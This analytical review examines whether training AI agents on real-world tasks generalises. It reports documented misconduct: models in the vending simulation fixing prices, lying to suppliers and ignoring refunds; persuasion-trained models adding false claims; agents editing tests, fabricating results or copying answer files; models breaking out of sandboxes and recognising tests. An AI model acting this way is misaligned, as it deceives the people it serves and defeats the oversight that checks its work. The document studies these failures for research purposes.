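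The model does not imply that every omission is harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider duties where work on one makes the other easier, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measurable duty. For example, an agent that has to understand a code library to repair it may then find the library easier to document. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, noted that recent studies had observed real workers moving effort towards the activities that earned pay, as the models predict. According to the survey, the theory also predicts that employers will rarely tie pay to explicit measures in complex jobs, which are the jobs that consequential tasks try to capture.

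### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on outcomes that companies and politicians pursue. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 invented characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one.

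El and Zou tried two training methods. The first taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Neither method rewarded lying, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the test messages for several kinds of misconduct. The table gives the results of the second method. Win-rate gains are percentage points above 50% in contests against the same model before training.

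| Misconduct | Qwen's gain in win rate | Qwen's misconduct, before and after | Llama's gain in win rate | Llama's misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
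| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the trained model's praised its soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78. The audience couldn't look up either claim, so the model faced no penalty for making things up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might catch and punish this.

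The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. The paper's summary reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which means about three more false posts per hundred. GPT-4o graded the messages three times and found nearly the same rates each time, so the result is solid in that respect. The evidence for the reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker, because two of the three gradings of the untrained Llama model put misrepresentation at 2.54%, and so did two of the three gradings of the trained one. El and Zou also count populism as misconduct, which is disputable, and they concede that populism can express genuine public feeling.

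The experiment was repeated with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by life story. The models again learned to win, but the misconduct changed. On average across models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. So what a model learns to do depends on what its audience rewards, which isn't always dishonesty. The main comparison is with models that didn't get the extra training, so some of the change may come from the training itself and not from selecting winning messages.

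El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions from the Llama model, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the result with the simulated audience, so training did make the model more persuasive to people. The test did not establish whether the false claims caused this preference. But a seller who looked only at sales would have seen a successful product and had no reason to look for false claims. Similarly, models that learn from users' ratings can learn to flatter their users.

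### A vending machine business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built a smaller version of the million-dollar test. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) mainly tested whether a model could act coherently over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its vending machine, announced it was closing the business, and then sent an email protesting fees charged after the closure.

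Newer models rarely have that problem, and the current version is more like real commerce. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers customers. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The instructions say to maximize profit, that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, and that unrealized profits do not count. Holmstrom and Milgrom give goodwill, the satisfaction and loyalty of a firm's customers, as an example of an asset that is impossible to measure. In the last weeks of the year, goodwill is worth almost nothing to the agent but would be worth a good deal to a real owner.

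In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a contest between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it dropped its price to $2.14. When Opus 5 matched that price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Over the series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also deliberately ignored customers who were owed refunds.

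Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a different pattern, in which none of the three models colluded on prices but all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was already getting a discount that its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote a policy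 in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Misconduct was not necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, an average of $15,515, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Opus 5.5 made $9,235. These models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a given model would earn more by lying. The matched quote is better evidence on that point, because there the lie lowered the price.

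### A prompt for profit and training for profit

Vending-Bench doesn't prove that training on profit produces cartels, because Andon Labs didn't train the models on the bank balance. It told them to maximize the balance and recorded what they did. The models' conduct could come from the wording of the instructions, from habits learned in other training, or from treating the exercise as a game. If they treated it as a game, their conduct may not show how they would run a real business, just as someone who plays ruthlessly in a property board game may not be a ruthless landlord. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. Russia that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has established that current models do.

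El and Zou's experiment separates the two causes better. The models' instructions asked for truthfulness both before and after training, so the instructions can't explain the change. A similar experiment on Vending-Bench would train a model on its final balance and compare its conduct before and after training under the same prompt. It would then repeat the comparison with a prompt that also asks for honesty. Until somebody does this, Vending-Bench can only show which behaviors training might reinforce. If an agent sometimes invents a quote, and the invented quote wins a lower price, reinforcement learning on the balance will tend to make invented quotes more common. The dishonesty might then spread to other kinds of work, as learned shortcuts for satisfying a grader sometimes do.

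A later result makes Vending-Bench harder to use for judging conduct. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of a run by Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in a real shop, or worse if it thinks that nobody real can be hurt.

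### Adding what the score leaves out

Defenders of training on consequential tasks can reasonably reply that if the balance leaves out honesty, the developer can deduct money for every lie, or teach honesty separately and then train on the balance. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers can restrict what workers may do instead of using rewards, and that firms rely on restrictions where performance is hard to assess.

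In the ten-hour example, it matters how the developer adds checking to the reward. If an hour of checking earns the same reward as an hour of output, every split earns the same total, and the agent has no reason to prefer the best one. If output earns slightly more, the agent goes back to h = 10. A minimum works better. If output earns a reward only after five hours of checking, the agent chooses h = 5 and the value is 5. If the developer sets the minimum at two hours, the agent chooses h = 8 and the value is 4. The repair therefore depends on how well the developer knows how much checking the work needs, and on whether the grader can distinguish real checking from pretended checking.

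Some constraints are easy to write down. El and Zou based their definition of misrepresentation on the US law against deceptive trade practices, and they suggest using detectors for such misconduct during training to suppress it, though they say no single detector will cover everything that could go wrong. In their check against human judgement, GPT-4o missed four of ten messages that encouraged harmful behaviour. Andon Labs' definition of a lie depends on finding the true figure in the model's text or an admission in its reasoning, so a penalty based on it would also miss some cases, namely lies that left neither.

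Companies also have uneven incentives to add constraints. El and Zou point out that deceptive marketing and disinformation usually harm the public, while the company that deploys the model gets the sales. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI blocked the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

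Recent models partly support the defence. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can nearly eliminate one kind of misconduct, though Andon Labs doesn't say what Anthropic changed. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that honesty and profit are compatible. But although Opus 5.5 stopped colluding, it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so learning to avoid one offence did not teach it to avoid the others. Improvements have also failed to last from one model to the next. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and dropped their other deceptive practices. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that the deception had returned, and that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, even though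 GPT-6 Astra had not.

Anthropic has reported a larger improvement outside commerce. It gave models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model far more likely to fail at a task than to break a rule, at least under test. However, Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and the outputs of both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some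 of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore depend on the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

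## Does practice on a sample of real tasks improve the rest of the work?

Even if the reward for a task captured everything people want, training would still cover only the tasks the developer has. People have already fixed the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so practicing on them is useful only if it makes the agent better at fixing other bugs.

An agent could memorize the 500 repairs, as some models partly have. It could also learn features specific to the collection, such as how Django's programmers name things and where they put their tests. That would help with the next fault in Django but not with a bank's accounting software. Or it could learn how to repair software in general, which includes reproducing a fault, tracing its cause and checking that the repair breaks nothing else. Training probably teaches some of each, and all three raise the score on the 500 repairs.

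Testing agents on new tasks can separate these effects. An agent that has only memorized repairs will fail on new faults in the same 12 libraries. An agent that has learned the libraries' peculiarities will do well on those faults but badly on unfamiliar software. If an agent also improves with other libraries, other tools or other occupations, it must have learned something more general.

### Why samples lean towards short tasks with quick checks

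*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains how the benchmark's 500 tasks came to be unlike most software work. The benchmark's makers searched a public code-sharing site for fixes that a library's maintainers had accepted and that also changed the library's tests. The grader needs those tests, but requiring them favours small, isolated bugs. Three people then checked each of about 1,600 candidates for a clear description and fair tests. This removed more than two-thirds of the candidates, including many broken tasks but also vague requests that a programmer might have managed with more context.

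Of the remaining tasks, 87% are bug fixes and only 9% are requests for new features. The checkers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five of the 12 libraries account for over 80%.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with tasks from the company's own engineers. The engineers' median task changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. Their requests are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks, so the agent has to work out more for itself. Cursor's engineers may not be typical either, but the filtering would produce a difference in this direction. For training,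 Cursor chose a mix of tasks to reflect the most common uses of its editor.

Other occupations probably have the same bias. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) ranks occupations by how feasible it is to train AI to do them with RL, on the premise that RL works best where outcomes can be verified and a computer can simulate the work environment. Checklists widen the range by letting developers grade some subjective work, but reconciling two sets of accounts is still much easier to turn into a training task than winning back an unhappy client.

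### What would a model that scored 90% still be unable to do?

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the researcher Shashwat Goel (writing as shash42) suggests finding such gaps in advance by asking what a model would still be unable to do if someone trained it on enough similar tasks to score 90% on the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the answer might include designing a new system or interpreting a vague request. A score of 90% would be good evidence that the model can make small, well-described repairs to Python libraries, but it wouldn't mean it could do 90% of a software engineer's work.

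One of Goel's examples, *PostTrainBench* (2026), tests how far agents can automate post-training, the part of AI research in which companies turn a raw model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small language model that has had only its initial training, and 10 hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The best agent in the original results averaged 23.2%, while the versions that the models' own developers had trained averaged 51.1%.

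RL is hard to do on a model of this size with one processor in 10 hours. It is easier to find examples of a stronger model's reasoning online and train the small model to imitate them, which researchers call distillation. According to Goel, the two leading agents at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, did this in most runs, and much of an agent's score depended on finding examples from a recent, strong model. Distillation does improve the small model. But a company training the world's best model has no stronger model to copy, so an agent could score 90% by distillation and still be unable to do the research that people take the benchmark to represent.

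An agent's average score on PostTrainBench also poorly predicts how it will do on a particular benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised one small model's score on a test of calling software functions to 93.5%, above the 84.0% of the developer's own version. On ArenaHard, which tests open-ended answers, it got the model to only 13.6%, against 49.2% for the developer's version. Opus 4.8 did worse on function calls (47.0%) and better on ArenaHard (37.2%).

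Benchmark makers introduce another bias if they keep only the tasks that a current model fails. Goel gives the example of a model that solves 70% of the candidate tasks. The makers discard those tasks, so the model scores 0% on the benchmark at launch. If it failed the remaining tasks purely by bad luck, an equally good new model would score 70% on them, and people would mistake this for a huge advance. Goel acknowledges that some of the remaining tasks are harder, but even a little luck in the selection makes later progress look faster than it is.

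### What a larger sample buys

Luck affects a score less as the sample grows, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error. Suppose somebody draws n tasks independently and at random from the work of interest and gives them to an agent that has never seen them. Let p be the share of all such work that the agent would complete. The probability that its score differs from p by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t ≈ 1.36/√n, so halving t takes four times as many tasks. With 95% confidence, a score on 20 tasks is within about 30 percentage points of p, and a score on 500 tasks is within about 6.

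Open Philanthropy was willing to fund suites with as few as ten or twenty tasks. A score of 50% on a suite that small would be compatible with a true rate of 20% or 80%. The inequality covers the worst case, and exact calculations often give somewhat narrower ranges. The inequality also assumes a random sample, and adding more tasks does not correct a biased one. A score on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks may be a precise estimate of how well an agent fixes bugs collected in the same way, but a poor estimate of how well it does other software work.

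The guarantee also requires that nobody used those tasks to train or choose the agent, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version is selecting partly for luck. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, and their scores are independent. The last column of the table gives the median score of the highest-scoring version.

| Tasks | Margin for one untouched agent | Margin that holds for all 1,000 versions at once | Typical best score when every true rate is 50% |
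|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | 51 points | 85% |
| 100 | 14 points | 23 points | 66% |
| 500 | 6 points | 10 points | 57% |

The margins are wider because they allow for 1,000 chances to be wrong instead of one. They hold only if the developer chose all 1,000 versions before seeing any scores. In practice, a developer uses each score to design the next version, so later versions depend on the tasks, and even the wider margins can be too narrow. If the developer trains the agent on the tasks themselves, no margin holds, because the agent may have memorized the answers.

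### A developer that trains only for what the test covers

Even if no answers leak and every score is accurate, a developer who knows which kinds of work a test covers can neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a developer, who wants a high score, and an evaluator, who wants AI that is good at all the work people need.

The game has a set of tasks, each weighted by how often people need it. A task can be a whole type of work, and its score can be the true success rate, so memorized answers don't affect it. The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks, and the developer may know a few that the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator announces how it will select and score tasks, the developer decides what model to train, and the evaluator then runs the test.

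Suppose people need code repaired in Python and Java equally often. A model's success is x on Python and y on Java, and limited capacity keeps x² + y² at or below 1. If the published test covers only Python, the developer chooses x = 1 and y = 0, and the average success on the work people need is 0.5. With equal effort on both, x and y would each be about 0.71, and so would the average.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result if the evaluator doesn't know every task. They prove it by adding a missing task that matters a great deal and that a different model does best. This shows that harm is always possible, but not that every incomplete benchmark causes it.

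The evaluator can do better by keeping its list secret and drawing one task from it at random. The developer then trains for whatever it thinks might come up. If it thinks Python and Java are equally likely, it trains for both, even if the list contains only Python. The public's loss is at most 4Bd, where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task, and d measures how far the developer's expectations are from the true weights, from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The method therefore depends on what the developer believes. A developer that correctly guesses that the list contains only Python will again ignore Java.

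A score on one task is very noisy. Using k tasks cuts the variance to roughly 1/k, but the developer also learns from each published result what the evaluator tends to test. If the developer's expectations were right at the start, the public's loss after t rounds is at most 4Bkt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks in the universe. With 400 tasks and 8 in each test, this bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. The evaluator can counter this by looking for neglected kinds of work, for instance through users' complaints, and shifting its tests towards that work. The loss then rises at first and later falls, though some may remain if the corrections contain errors.

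To test the theory, Truong and colleagues took the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and described each question by how much it draws on eight underlying skills. They then simulated the game with 400 of these questions as tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, which drew on only four of the skills. The developer stayed well below the best possible result when the test was fixed and public, no matter how many tasks it included, but came close when the test was random, provided it knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to learn from. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss peaked and then fell. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update them rarely, which the paper describes as the default for many benchmarks.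 For example, HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

This experiment used a simulation and did not train a language model. The skill profiles come from real data, but the simulation assumes that a model has a fixed amount of skill to divide, so every gain in one area causes a loss in another. Narrow training does much less harm if practice with Python also improves a model's Java, which experiments would need to test.

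### Practice in a single simple environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models with RL in one environment at a time and tested them in the other four. The five environments were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores in text form, and a simulated grid world. The training generalized well within an environment. For example, practice on the shop's easy tasks raised the larger model's success on the shop's hard tasks by 60 points.

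The models improved by 15 to 79 points in the environment where they had trained, but by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the others. Some gains in other environments were much larger. After practice with the search engine, the larger model's success rate in the shop rose from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because it had learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant facts. But after practice in the grid world, the rate fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely on the list. *Gym-V* (2026) reports similar failures in visual puzzles and games, where a model learned a default strategy that was wrong for the next game.

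Training also tends to help less on tasks that differ more from the ones practised. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on computer-generated decision problems. The model's score rose by an average of 0.56 on held-out problems of the kinds it had practised, 0.63 on closely related kinds, and only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups with a different structure. Even so, the trained model made 3.4 times as much money as the original in a simulated shop, over five runs of each.

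### Practice on realistic work

Experiments with more realistic work have had better results. Several come from Surge, which builds training tasks and so has an interest in showing that they work. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated the customer-support department of a computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. After RL on 1,000 support tasks, the model GLM 4.6 improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 held-out tasks from the same company, and from 68.7% to 76.1% on another benchmark of retail customer service. It also improved from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks range from marking students' assignments to managing servers. The team credits the realism, variety and expert-written checklists of its tasks, but it did not train on worse tasks for comparison, so the cause is uncertain.

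Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested transfer more widely. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model already specialized in programming, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent had to change an existing program, and in the other 700 it had to produce something with command-line tools. They tested the model on six benchmarks, checked that no training task came from any of them, and did not use them to tune the training.

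| Benchmark | Tasks | Main difference from training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format, other tasks | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger new features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Different software around the model | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
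| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Builds lasting hours, different software | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, is also the least certain. The model solved five tasks after training, up from one, but the exact 95% confidence intervals for the two results (about 0% to 25% before and 9% to 49% after) overlap. The evidence for transfer is much stronger when the benchmarks are combined. If the training had no effect, a combined gain at least as large as the one observed would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

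The training seems to have taught the model to finish its work. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. The reward encouraged this because it rose with the share of tests passed and dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. The researchers chose their examples from tasks that the model had newly solved, so the examples don't show how common the change was. They also think the model already had most of the necessary knowledge. This kind of practice might therefore help an agent less if it doesn't know the subject.

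If training improves other work by teaching a model habits of finishing tasks, practice in one occupation should help in another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

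*GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study with no connection to Surge, also found transfer between occupations, but it trained models to imitate 2,169 examples of a stronger model's office work instead of using RL. The test used 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, 13 of which also appeared in the training data. When a judge compared the trained model's work with the original model's, the trained model had a win rate of 69% in the 13 occupations it had practised and 74% in the 31 it had not, a difference within sampling error. None of the 39,201 training files matched a file in the benchmark, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. But the examples came from 15 of 16 broad sectors of the economy, so the unpractised occupations may have resembled practised ones.

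### How much variety does the training need?

The successful experiments used between 363 and 2,169 tasks or examples, few enough for many developers to afford. Some developers use far more. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 examples from 65 occupations for a model to imitate, and raised its success on long tasks in banking, consulting and law from 13.4% to 25.2%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a new model, describes RL in thousands of artificial workplaces.

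Training in a wider variety of environments usually helps, up to a point. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared training on 10 computer environments with training on 80, using 3,000 examples each, and then doubled the examples for the 80. Wider variety and more examples each improved the result. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 environments to 75 improved the use of unfamiliar tools more than going from 75 to 85, perhaps because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that adding environments sometimes made agents worse when the total amount of computation stayed the same. These agents had to interpret images, and what they learned in different environments interfered. Training on 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little conflict, could produce better results than training on the full pool of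 200.

Variety can matter more than whether the tasks are real. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model that practised on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than one that practised on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Contest problems are not consequential tasks, but the result is a reason to doubt that using real tasks is enough to make training generalize.

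The gain also depends on how the agent learns. *SEAL* (2026) found that ordinary RL on 400 examples raised average scores with unfamiliar tools by only about one point. Changing the environments as the agent learned made the gain two to four times as large. *GDPevo* (2026) had agents write down lessons from five business tasks and apply them in another department, without changing the model's weights. Lessons from worked examples usually didn't help and often made results worse, by 5 points in the worst case, when an agent applied lessons from finance to resource planning. When agents instead learned from feedback on their own attempts, lessons from customer management raised their success in finance by 5.9 points, more than the 2.6 points they gained in customer management itself.

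All these experiments measured transfer with tasks that a program or a judge could grade soon after the agent finished. They are good evidence that practice on some gradable work can improve other gradable work. They don't show whether it also improves work that is hard to grade, such as pension advice or the design of a system that others will have to maintain for ten years.

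## Can a model score well without doing the task?

Even when a task is exactly what people want done and has a clear result, a developer can only reward evidence that the agent did it. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes writing a grader for a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer and leave it running at the login screen. The grader searched the simulated disk for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files and for a picture that the setup process creates along with the user's account. It also compared a screenshot with reference images of the login screen and required a match of at least 85%. These are good signs of a working installation, but an agent could in principle produce them without installing Windows.

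### What each kind of grader misses

Software tests check only the cases that their writers thought to include. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a fix to a login service that passed its tests despite dropping the requirement for an encrypted connection. Tests also check only results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a grader that checks only final answers gives the same reward for careful reasoning and a lucky guess, so such graders are less robust than people often assume.

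A checklist can cover work that is hard to test, but an agent may satisfy an item without doing the work it describes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. An automatic checker confirmed that the report contained three accuracy figures and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible figures and handed in an empty file. The submission passed every check, and only a second checker that recomputed the results exposed the fabrication.

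A language model that reads the agent's work can notice a suspicious line that no test would catch. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A model judge detected unambiguous cases very well, and adding hidden tests helped little. Judges do worse on complicated work. In *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that honest agents can't pass, model judges detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% in full code libraries. According to Bercovich, the rules of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work, allow a model judge only in rare cases and only with evidence that it almost never errs, such as several different models always reaching the same verdict. Even then, the models may all make the same mistake, and an agent trained against a judge can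 learn to exploit that judge's biases.

Human raters can apply unwritten standards. Maintainers of open-source projects, for example, reject some code that passes its tests. But raters also respond to things other than quality. The survey lists an authoritative tone, neat formatting, length and agreement with the rater's opinions as features that training tends to exaggerate. Live users have the same weakness, and Cursor's agent has found shortcuts while training on their reactions.

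### Software that passes the tests it was built against

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping the results and filtering them separately, while a hidden test might check all three at once. The specification already requires these combinations, so a finished system should pass both sets.

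Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference version under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with one over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps.

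| Program an agent produced | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database with features that worked only separately | 100% | 35% |
| Compiler that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The agent in the second row stored the answers for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which did not work for any other program. The software managing its attempts kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests, so it selected the table over the genuine compiler.

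Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that passed their individual tests but couldn't share information with each other. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, though much of it looks like ordinary unfinished work. The distinction matters for judging the agent's conduct, but exploits and unfinished work both score well on the visible tests, so training on those tests would reinforce both. The experiment involved no training and shows what agents produce when they can rerun the tests as they work.

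### When honest work is hard or impossible

*ImpossibleBench* isolates deliberate shortcuts by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. For example, the description may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone and report any conflict, so an agent that obeys them scores zero.

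OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value, and four other leading models passed between 39% and 70%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the equivalent short problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, behaved differently from one call to the next, or redefined when two values count as equal.

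These rates are weak evidence of how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution. They are more relevant to training, because real tasks can have tests that reject correct repairs, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. If a training task has such a test, the reward may go mainly to agents that pass it by departing from the task description.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected cheating on the short problems. With loose instructions to implement the description and pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems that had directly contradictory tests. When told to stop and explain any flaw in the tests, it cheated on 1%, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33%. In full code libraries, stricter wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made agents worse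 at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance, but they could still cheat in other ways.

Thaman studied the more usual situation, in which an honest solution exists. Agents had to clean data, search server logs, speed up a program or reconstruct lost records, in workspaces where a shortcut was available. In one run, o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. Thaman says the workspaces contain no deliberately planted weaknesses and follow the common practice of leaving scoring files where the agent can read them. Among 13 models, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

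Thaman then made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. The median number of actions in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and all 13 models took more shortcuts. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%. Chance could explain the rise for Sonnet 4.5, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. In jobs made of linked steps, shortcuts also became much more common at the fifth step, which was the first step whose result the agent couldn't check.

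When a model's reasoning was visible, 72% of the runs with shortcuts included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was an efficient way to finish. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many runs with shortcuts but would miss those in which the agent gives no reason.

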